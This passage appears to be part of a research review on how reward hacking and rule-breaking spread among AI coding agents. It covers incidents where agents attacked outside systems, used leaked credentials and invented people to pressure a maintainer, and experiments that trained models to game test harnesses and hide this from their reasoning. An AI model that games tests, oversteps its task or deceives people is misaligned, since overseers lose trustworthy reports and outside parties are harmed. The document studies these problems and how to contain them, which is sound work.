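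### Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute

The third case involves another company's model and a much smaller group. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions across 10 runs where agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

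One agent, whose model AISI's summary does not name, left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left accounts and other material with instructions for reuse, and later agents found and used them. The runs were supposed to be independent, but an agent in a later run could start with resources that an earlier one had prepared. Help seems to have passed from earlier agents to later ones rather than back and forth. AISI's summary does not give the number of agents that benefited.

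As at OpenAI, the testers had turned off the filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could reach GitHub without breaking out of anything. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted area. But agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed, so AISI does not think the faulty prompts fully explain the misbehavior. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than a simulation.

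### Did the group make agents behave worse?

The agents on OpenAI's board behaved worse than most agents do. The board may have led them to do things they would not have done alone, or it may have attracted agents that were already cheating. OpenAI supports the first explanation when it lists, among the causes of the incident, messages that led other models to "deviate from their goal".

Much of the evidence in the two reports fits the second. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, and most of those had tasks that no model had solved. They usually found the board while searching the package server for a way to cheat. Agents could also misbehave without a group. On May 13, an agent looking for the missing protein file used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login, and OpenAI doesn't mention other agents prompting it. In AISI's tests, the worst conduct came mainly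 from a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it.

Selection better explains which agents came to the board than what they did there. On the morning of July 11, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one of them confirmed that the method worked, the share rose within hours to more than 90 percent. These agents were already on the board, so the arrival of new cheaters cannot account for most of the rise. The messages gave them a target, working credentials and a tested method, and most of them would have found none of these alone.

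That shows that the group made its members more capable of harm, but not necessarily less scrupulous. The evidence that it changed what they were willing to do is weaker. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". KAM1196A decided to give up its own chances under pressure from a fellow agent, though it may not have followed through. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and such quotations come from a small number of transcripts. The group could also restrain its members, as it did with the vetoed email.

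Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, so they cannot tell whether it led agents to attack outside companies. They would need to compare these agents with others that had equally hopeless tasks and equally large budgets but never found the board. If the others also tended to attack outside companies, the board mainly gathered such agents in one place. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the agents that search hardest for a way to cheat are also the most likely to find a board. A better test would show the messages only to a random selection of agents.

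## How a cheat passes through code, memory and plans

The OpenAI agents found the message board by searching for it, which makes it hard to tell how the messages affected them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the study whose rule for confirming a hack appeared earlier, Hu and colleagues ran an experiment in which they chose what each agent read. They trained small coding models, the source agents, to cheat. They then showed the source agents' work to models without that training, the target agents, and counted how often the target agents cheated too.

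### Training the source agents

Hu and colleagues started with four open models of 7 to 14 billion weights and trained each in three stages.

1. **Background documents.** Each model read about 47,000 invented documents that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written around seven facts. The facts covered the three known tricks for fooling the testing tool and described them as misaligned reward hacking. This stage imitates a model that has come across such material in its early training.
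2. **Ordinary instruction training.** The models learned to follow instructions from 50,000 conversations, after the researchers had filtered out any that mentioned the tricks.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The models practised on 1,461 hard competitive-programming problems for 500 steps of GRPO, with a prompt that did not mention cheating.

The reward in the third stage was

reward = 4 × E × T + F

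where E is 1 if the leaky evaluator passes the code, T is 1 if the response contains a complete reasoning section, and F is a score between 0 and 1 for formatting. A pass was therefore worth four points however the model obtained it. The strict evaluator played no part in the reward.

All four models learned to cheat. The documents had taught them about the tricks while condemning their use. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly ended the test run early (the exit trick), while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed how the tool reported its results (the reporting trick). Gemma and Llama left the trick out of their written reasoning in nearly every confirmed hack, although the reward didn't favour hiding it.

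In a second version of the training, the researchers skipped the documents and described the tricks in the prompt. They tried five wordings, from a request to cheat to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat. The models learned to cheat under all five, although they learned more slowly and cheated somewhat less when the prompt prohibited it. One of the Qwen models still recognised the tricks as hacks when asked about them in the abstract, but when asked about using them in its own code, it often described them as safeguards against hacking.

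The documents taught the source about the cheat, and the reinforcement learning made it a habit. To find out which stage mattered, Hu and colleagues also built sources with only one of the two. These sources rarely passed even the leaky evaluator, so the researchers gave them extra attempts to collect enough passing code. Targets that read this code almost never cheated. None produced a confirmed hack when the source had only the reinforcement learning. When it had only the documents, the highest rate of confirmed hacks for any target was 2.1 percent.

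A further control suggests that this training did not make the cheat spread more than a plain instruction would. When the researchers told an ordinary Gemma model to use the exit trick and encourage its teammates to do the same, it produced hacks about as often as the trained Gemma, and the hacks spread at similar rates. Targets seem to respond to what the code contains rather than how its author came to write it.

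### Copying from a teammate's code

In the basic test, a target received a new problem together with 3, 5 or 10 of the source's earlier submissions. These submissions were for other problems, so the target could learn an approach from them but not copy an answer. Hu and colleagues told the target that the examples came from the team's library and had passed the automated grader, but neither encouraged nor forbade cheating. Each of 14 target models attempted 163 problems three times under each condition.

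The table gives the percentage of a target's submissions that were confirmed hacks.

| Target | Reporting trick, 3 examples | Reporting trick, 10 examples | Exit trick, 3 examples | Exit trick, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 76.7 | 2.5 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
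| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The other six targets, all open models, never exceeded 1.1 percent. One was an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which rarely picked up the reporting trick from the trained copy of the same model, although much stronger commercial models often did.

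Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tricks to their appearance. The reporting trick sits in a separate file that looks like reusable test equipment. The trained Gemma's exit trick was usually a bare command with no visible connection to the problem.

They also point out that a target must be both able and willing to use a trick, so a low rate does not show that a model is well behaved. Inability may explain the low rates of the small open models, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5, which is a strong programmer. The ranking of companies probably does not generalize well, because Vaid, who used a different kind of cheat, found that OpenAI's models copied it readily while Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

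GPT-5.5 seemed less resistant after it had failed. In a second test, if a target's first submission failed, it saw the error output and could try again for up to eight rounds, with the source's code still in its context. GPT-5.5 cheated on 14.5 percent of the tasks it had initially failed if it had been shown three examples of the reporting trick, and on 24.9 percent if it had been shown ten. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 12.8 and 19.2 percent.

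These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because they exclude every task the target passed at the first attempt, whether honestly or by cheating. Opus 4.7's rate fell to 17.9 percent with ten examples, but this may not be a real improvement, because many of the tasks on which it would cheat had already been excluded. The pressure of failing could also cause some cheating without any bad example. It probably does not explain most of GPT-5.5's cheating, since the rate was only 3.9 percent when the ten examples came from Gemma and used the exit trick, although GPT-5.5's figures varied widely between repetitions.

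### Chains that outlast the source

A cheat that spreads only while its source is present would be fairly easy to contain. To test whether a cheat could keep spreading without its source, Hu and colleagues built chains of six targets, all running the same model. The source supplied examples only to the first target. That target's passing submissions became the examples for the second, and so on, and nobody added or removed hacks.

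On the full set of problems, honest solutions usually crowded out the hacks. The researchers then built a hard set for each model from the problems it solved in at most four of eight attempts without a source. On these problems, several chains kept cheating after the source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the exit trick, the share of hacks grew along the chain, whether each target saw 3, 5 or 10 examples.

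Later agents also changed the cheat, placing the exit command inside otherwise normal code and adding comments to justify it. These justifications became more common and, as rated by Claude Opus 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, more persuasive. Hu and colleagues then used the sixth agent in the Gemini chain as a new source. With ten examples from this agent, Qwen3-235B's cheating rate was 87.1 percent, compared with 15.6 percent when the original Gemma model was the source. The new source also raised the rate from 19.1 to 59.8 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 0 to 1.4 percent for GPT-5.5.

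The new source had never been trained to cheat, yet its version of the trick spread better than the original. Nobody had rewarded the agents in between for persuading others, but each had written down reasons for its own code, and the next agent had read them.

### The propagation factor

Whether a rare cheat grows or fades depends partly on how much honest work surrounds it. Suppose a small share x of one agent's passing submissions are hacks, and the next agent sees k of the passing submissions as examples. The chance that one of them is a hack is about kx, and the chance of two is small enough to ignore.

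Let θ₁ be the probability that a target produces a hack after seeing exactly one. About kxθ₁ of its attempts then end in a hack. In nearly all its other attempts it sees no hacks, and a share u₀ of these pass. Because only passing submissions go on to the next agent, the new share of hacks is about kxθ₁ divided by u₀. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

R = kθ₁/u₀

which is the propagation factor. Above 1, a rare cheat spreads, and below 1 it dies out.

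Suppose that k is 5, θ₁ is 0.15, and 2 percent of the shared submissions are hacks. In 1,000 attempts, the target sees a hack about 100 times and copies it about 15 times. On easy tasks, where honest attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, these 15 hacks join roughly 900 honest passes and make up 1.6 percent of the next pool. R is 0.75/0.9, or 0.83. On hard tasks, where honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time, the same 15 hacks join about 300 honest passes and make up almost 5 percent of the next pool. R is 0.75/0.3, or 2.5.

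In this example, the cheat spreads on hard tasks because the agents produce less honest work, so the cheat makes up a larger share of the total, even though the agents are no more inclined to cheat. In practice, difficulty may also change θ₁, since an agent that cannot solve a problem has more reason to use a trick.

Hu and colleagues derive the formula under these assumptions:

- Agents draw their examples independently and at random, with replacement, from the previous agent's passing work.
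- The chance of cheating depends only on how many of the examples are hacks, and stays the same along the chain.
- Agents never cheat without having seen a hack.
- Some attempts pass without a confirmed hack, so u₀ is above zero.

The second assumption fails when comments become more persuasive, because θ₁ then rises from one agent to the next. The formula also applies only to rare hacks. A cheat with R below 1 can still grow if it already fills much of the pool, since several bad examples together may lead a target to cheat when one would not. u₀ also counts programs that pass in ways the rule for confirmed hacks does not cover, such as storing the expected answers, so it only approximates the honest success rate.

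Chance also matters when an agent makes few attempts. In the example above, each attempt has about a 1.5 percent chance of producing a hack. An agent that makes 100 attempts has a 78 percent chance of producing at least one, but an agent that makes 20 has only a 26 percent chance. If it produces none, the chain has lost the cheat, even on hard tasks where R is 2.5.

To measure R, the researchers gave two Gemini models one hacked example and four honest ones, then five honest examples, and compared the results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hack came with a justification and below 1 when it didn't. R was also below 1 for the same model on the full set of problems and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and in these cases the chains lost the cheat. Honest work was scarce on the hard tasks with or without the justifying comments,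 so for this model the comments determined whether the cheat would spread or fade.

A second experiment tested the idea of dilution directly. The researchers mixed correct solutions into the pool of candidates, so that a fraction π came from this supply and the rest from the agents. The factor becomes

R = (1 − π)kθ₁ / ((1 − π)u₀ + π)

and, with their measured values, it should fall to 1 when π is about 0.53. Without added solutions, the hacks multiplied. At 0.36 they persisted, and at 0.53 and 0.69 they declined. At the highest level, all three chains had stopped sharing hacks by the third agent. This is a good match, though for a single model and trick, and the measurements used hacks from the same kind of chain that they were then used to predict. In the worked example, the hard tasks would need about 31 percent supplied solutions to bring R down to 1. Code review can lower R as well,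 provided it removes hacks more often than honest work.

### Shared memory and plans

Another test used a shared memory instead of a selection of successful examples. In each of 12 rounds, the source and target worked separately on the same task, then recorded their code and its test results in the memory, which the target could read in later rounds. The reporting trick appeared in 28.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions, 16.0 percent of Qwen3-235B's, 14.0 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of GPT-5.5's.

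For Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these rates are well below those for direct examples. The memory was empty in the first round, and afterwards it held failures and the target's own work alongside the source's hacks, which may have diluted the hacks' effect. The more persuasive exit trick from the end of the Gemini chain did better here too, reaching 61.3 percent with Qwen3-235B.

A cheat can also pass between agents without any code. Hu and colleagues asked their two sources, which had trained only as programmers, to write plans in ordinary language for a programmer agent to carry out. The Qwen source told the programmer to cheat in about 72 percent of its plans, and in almost all of these it openly said the aim was to get round the tests. The Gemma source told the programmer to cheat in 31 percent of its plans and disguised the trick in about a third of those.

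All 13 models that received Qwen's plans produced some confirmed hacks. The researchers left out GPT-5.5 because filters on OpenAI's service blocked the test. With plans from an untrained Qwen model, no target cheated on more than 1 percent of problems, even after repeated failures. The next table compares Qwen's plans with its code for five of the targets. The last column covers up to 16 attempts per problem and counts a problem if any attempt was a hack, so part of the rise comes from the extra attempts.

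| Target | Ten code examples (%) | Plan, one attempt (%) | Plan revised after each failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 16.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 13.3 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

The ranking of models by how often they adopt the cheat is almost reversed between code and plans. Llama and the larger Qwen model never picked up the trick from the code examples, but they often followed a plan that stated it explicitly. Opus 4.7 copied the trick from code most of the time but usually did not carry it out when a plan included it. Stronger models may reject an openly stated cheat more easily than one that looks like part of a teammate's normal working files. A model that seems safe in one role can therefore be vulnerable in another.

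Gemma's plans had much less effect. No target cheated on more than 1.2 percent of problems after a single attempt, and the highest rate with revised plans was 6.1 percent.

### Who gets the work and whose answer survives

A cheating agent can influence a team even if no other agent copies it. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns each task to one of the others. Hu and colleagues gave orchestrators a choice of four programmers, one of which was a trained source. The orchestrators could see each programmer's earlier code, its pass rate on the leaky tests, and labels for its size and cost. Their instructions were to get as many tasks as possible solved correctly without spending too much.

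Several orchestrators chose the source more often than an ordinary version of the same model with the same labels. The preference remained when the researchers removed size and cost. The orchestrators relied on a pass rate that the cheating had inflated, so they could prefer the source without approving of cheating. If the team also shares its code, sending more tasks to the source gives the other agents more hacks to read.

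Another common arrangement has several agents attempt one task and an aggregator combine their work. In this test, the aggregator saw four unnamed submissions with their test results, one from the source and three from ordinary models. The results cover only tasks where the source had passed. When at least one other submission also passed, every aggregator's final answer was a confirmed hack less than 1 percent of the time. When only the source had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 23.1 percent of cases with the Qwen source and 42.7 percent with the Gemma source. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5 and 12.8 percent, respectively. Many other aggregators rejected the hack every time, even though it was the only submission marked as a pass.

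As in the chains, the hack survived mainly where no agent had an honest solution that passed. Adding agents to a team protects the team from the hack only if those agents can solve the tasks honestly.

### Ideas that ask to be copied

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that, unlike a hacked program, contain a request to spread them. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To create such ideas, they had a language model rewrite prompts over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

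One experiment placed an idea in the instructions of the first agent in a team of six coding agents. That agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread in most models. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

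A second experiment resembled Hu and colleagues' chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so only their files carried over to the next meeting. An idea spreads when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that it passes the idea on at each meeting. For viruses that contained a request for a specific action, agents that had saved the message in the file containing their standing instructions infected the next agent 55 percent of the time, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected the next agent 17 percent of the time and would need six meetings each.

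Ideologies often lost their content as they passed from agent to agent. A message about American dominance turned into one about the computers the agents ran on, but kept spreading. The versions that kept their meaning usually included an instruction to copy the text word for word. The reward hack didn't need such an instruction, because Hu and colleagues passed on only code that the grader had accepted, which removed any version of the hack that no longer worked.

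Mind viruses proved easy to stop. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the agents' standing instructions, warning of self-spreading patterns of thought. The warning made the agents almost completely immune, even to viruses evolved specifically to overcome it, and some agents persuaded infected partners to delete the message. Giving agents a task also reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents focused on the task and didn't mention the idea. On a simulated social network, where the agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message, text-only viruses failed to spread. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

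That warning might work less well against reward hacks. A mind virus has to contain a request to pass it on, which a warned agent can recognise. But a hacked program is presented as an example of successful work, and an agent copies it because it helps with the task. Hu and colleagues did not test a similar warning on their targets.

### Planted sources and a leaky test

Hu and colleagues planted the first cheat in every experiment. Their source agents had read thousands of documents about three particular tricks and then practised on tests that rewarded those tricks. The results show what can happen once a team includes an agent that often cheats, but not how often such agents arise. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of his experiments. Nobody planted a cheat in the OpenAI incident, but those agents searched for messages and chose which to answer, so a formula that assumes random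 examples would not describe them well.

The evaluator was deliberately exploitable, but the set-up is plausible because the weakness comes with normal use of a standard testing tool. However, a team that used the strict evaluator from the start would have rejected these hacks before they reached its library, though it would not have rejected programs that store the expected answers.

All the tasks were also short Python problems. In a real project, code stays in use for months. People may notice that it does not work, but it might be copied many more times before they do.

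Finally, every code example in the basic test and the chains came with a statement that it had passed the grader. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a target that copied the trick was responding to the code or to being told that the team's own tests had accepted it.

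## How approval, rejection and warnings affect copying

In November 2026, Vaid published 17 experiments that separate the effect of a cheat's code from the effect of its approval, each with a design and predictions fixed before it ran. He considers two explanations for copying: permission, where an accepted cheat shows an agent what the team tolerates, and method, where a cheat gives the agent a way to pass a test that honest code fails. Rejecting cheats should largely stop the copying if permission explains most of it, but if method does, a team also has to hide rejected cheats from agents.

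### A faulty test and a shared record

As described earlier, in Vaid's problems correct code always failed one of the visible tests, and the instructions forbade gaming that test. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task and could run the visible tests itself.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, the record automatically labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it did not. Because one test was wrong, all the honest code was labelled as rejected and every successful cheat as accepted. The team's instructions usually included one sentence explaining how acceptance worked.

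The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Of these, 16,129 ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results below are for Luna unless another model is named. Like Hu and colleagues, Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

### The sentence about acceptance

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid's next experiment showed that the difference came from the sentence about acceptance, although he describes the cheating as emerging spontaneously in teams. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. Team size also made little difference. With empty records, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

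These agents had no cheat to copy, so the method explanation cannot account for the increase. According to the sentence, the visible tests would decide whether the agents' work was accepted. Many put that ahead of the rule against cheating, even though the rule was still in the instructions and the sentence did not permit cheating.

In later rounds, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may arise because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably also tempts its teammates. Another experiment avoided this by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

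| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Luna's results from three of the experiments allow only a rough comparison of permission and method, because the agents did not all work under the same conditions.

| What the agent was told | No cheat in view | Cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about acceptance | 6 percent (4 of 68) | 64 percent (54 of 84) |
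| That passing code is accepted | 44 percent (30 of 68) | 96 percent (81 of 84) |

Either one was enough to produce a lot of cheating, and with both, nearly every agent cheated. Neither explanation is therefore sufficient by itself.

Who had written the cheat mattered less. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60. Saying that it came from an accepted teammate made no further difference. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) found something similar with factual and reasoning questions. Six open models abandoned a correct answer in 66.5 percent of cases when shown an unattributed wrong answer, compared with 10.3 percent when simply asked again. Much of what looks like social pressure may therefore be a reaction to text in the context.

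The source of a cheat did have some effect on copying in another of Vaid's experiments. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it was presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84).

### The same cheat under different labels

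Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed the information about it in the record. The table shows how often agents cheated with the ordinary accepted record and after one edit to it.

| Edit to the accepted record | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the accepted and rejected labels | 96 | 88 |
| Remove the sentence about acceptance | 96 | 81 |
| Add that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96 | 68 |
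| Say that the record is for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86 | 80 |
| Admit that the test is faulty (Luna) | 95 | 81 |
| Admit that the test is faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86 | 44 |
| Admit that the test is faulty (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 61 | 32 |

Agents copied a cheat far more often when it was accepted than when it was rejected, reversed or unlabelled, which supports the permission explanation. But most agents still copied a cheat labelled rejected, as the method explanation predicts. An agent can run the visible tests and see that the code passes despite the label.

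The line about the audit also said that the cheater had been penalised, so both the penalty and the reversal may have contributed to the fall to 68 percent. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), news of a penalty had a strong effect by itself. Twelve models advised a company on purchases under an environmental rule, and the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Breaking the rule only meant recommending a cheaper supplier, so the models did not need to copy a method. When fines were small and unlikely, news that a peer had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12 to 80 percent. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models. News about a peer can therefore change behaviour even when there is no method to copy, though in this study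 news of punishment had a wider effect than news of escape.

A note admitting that the test was faulty sharply reduced copying in two of the three models, even though agents could still see the cheat and its accepted label. A third possible explanation is that acceptance persuades agents that the code is correct, rather than that cheating is allowed. Some agents may have treated the accepted code as evidence of what the task required, and the note removed that reason to copy it.

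Agents often mentioned acceptance in their written reasoning. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". These stated reasons may not be the real ones, so Vaid also measured activity inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. He trained a probe, a simple detector, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap and even the unlabelled cheat scored well above 0, so the result only modestly supports the idea that labels act as permission.

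In another experiment, a second copy of Luna read each submission and decided whether to accept it. This reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Approval from a faulty test can mislead reviewers as well. In Hu and colleagues' study, separate verifier agents checked code before release and blocked most hacks. When the verifiers could also see that the leaky evaluator had passed the code, most of them let more hacks through. The verifiers that caught nearly every hack also rejected some genuine solutions. Asking programmer agents to review their own code reduced hacking in every model tested, but most models still produced some hacks.

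### A new problem and a fresh agent

Vaid tested whether cheating would continue without a cheat in view by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively.

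This result fits both explanations. An agent that stays in the conversation can still read the earlier approval and the earlier trick, and usually its own first cheat too. The notes apparently included little about the approval or the trick. Starting each task with a fresh agent may therefore be an easy protection, although it would not help if the new agent could still read the old record or if the notes described the trick.

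### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In each network he planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

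So cheating can spread without an accepted label. But the evidence for spread comes from a single problem. About a third of the agents in the networks worked on a second problem, and none of those 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating reached slightly more agents when the links were random than when each agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

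In a separate experiment, seeing honest work fail led some agents to cheat even though they had seen no method to copy and no approval of cheating. Of the agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

Vaid's planted cheater stayed in the network throughout, so the experiment does not show whether removing it would have helped. Research on opinions suggests that removal can come too late. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), groups of identical agents repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing what all the others had chosen. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

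P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, m is 0 and an agent chooses the first opinion about 60 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the group holds the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the chance falls to about 6 percent. The group can then settle with roughly 96 percent of agents holding the second opinion, even though h favors the first. With β at 2, this can happen only while h is below about 0.27, and a larger h brings the group back to the first opinion.

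With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the region where such traps exist, compared with about 30 percent with GPT-5 Mini. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 agents left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily. Vaid cites a related paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*.

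These agents stated opinions and had no task, memory or rule to break, so the formula may not apply to cheating. If it did, the danger would be greatest with models that only weakly prefer honest work, because a cheating majority among them could persist.

### Warnings and their timing

A warning from an honest agent can reduce copying. When the record had no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents copied the cheat. A chat message from the cheater recommending its approach made almost no difference (53 of 84), but a message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number to 18 of 84. In the large networks, cheating after three rounds was at 12 percent when honest agents gave warnings and 30 percent when they stayed silent.

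The same warning was much less effective when the cheat was labeled accepted in the record. After a warning, 82 percent of agents cheated with that label, but only 20 percent did without a label. Every agent could see the working code, so this is some of the best evidence that approval encourages cheating in ways other than supplying a method. Repeating the warning also reduced cheating, at least when there were no labels. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

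Vaid sensibly concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work, but the experiment did not vary when the warning arrived. It varied whether the record showed an accepted label. An early warning might become less effective if an accepted label appears later. Placement may also matter, because adding an honest agent's note to the accepted record, explaining why it had stopped, reduced copying only from 81 to 78 of 84.

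One reason a reminder can work is that an agent may go along with a group without being persuaded. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked open models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, while scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Many agents gave the peers' answer, but in three of four models, these agents' internal activity still clearly carried the unstated premise, in this case Spain. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, and nobody has run the same test on a copied cheat. But if agents that cheat also keep track of the rule, a warning may only need to increase the rule's influence on what they do.

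Disagreement without an argument seems less effective. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), when seven peers gave the same wrong answer, models switched to it in 13.3 percent of trials on average. The rate was 16.7 percent when the peers supposedly belonged to the model's own group, and it barely changed when one more group member gave the right answer. With no groups mentioned, asking the models to reason first halved the rate to 6.7 percent. The group member who disagreed gave only an answer, while the warnings in Vaid's experiments pointed to a specific fault and a rule the agents had already received.

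An open objection also had little effect in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026). In groups of 20, 16 agents were told to privately oppose a policy, but 64 to 94 percent of them, depending on the model, did not oppose it in public. After one participant voiced concerns and asked whether anyone agreed, opposition rose substantially in at most 26 percent of scenarios for seven of the eight models. The agents were playing characters told to fit in, but the conformity rate stayed above 50 percent when YS removed those instructions. The objection was also vague, and no rule required anyone to speak up.

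An honest example can reduce cheating even without a warning. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put three agents on a team with a scripted fourth and gave each agent a different problem with a faulty test. Across seven models, 62.9 percent of agents cheated when the scripted agent said nothing, 55.7 percent when it said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, and 66.2 percent when it said that it had cheated and that everyone did so.

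Cheating was common even after silence, probably in part because of the instructions. They said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, much like Vaid's sentence, and that the agent had already failed three times. They prohibited changing the test file but did not specifically prohibit special cases. The averages also combine very different results, since several models always or never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3 percent of the time after silence, 98.3 percent after the cheater's message and 45 percent after the honest one.

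Agents also adopted the cheater's justification. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 percent of those that had heard the cheater's message called cheating normal practice, compared with 3.4 percent of those that had heard nothing. One told its user that it was following "the team's established practice". The scripted message contained both a method and an excuse, so it is unclear which of the two led agents to cheat.

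Ozer and colleagues also told half the teams that a human auditor would read the chat. In those teams, 6.3 percent of agents discussed their own task in the chat, which was against the rules, compared with 3.2 percent in the other teams. Most of these messages pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report to.

### Models that copy and models that report

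A teammate's message can only help if it arrives before the agent has decided what to do. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every trial by Ozer and colleagues, and in 86 percent of them it had written the faulty test's answer into its code before the scripted teammate sent its message. It never opened the message. DeepSeek usually tried an honest solution first, which left time for a teammate to influence it.

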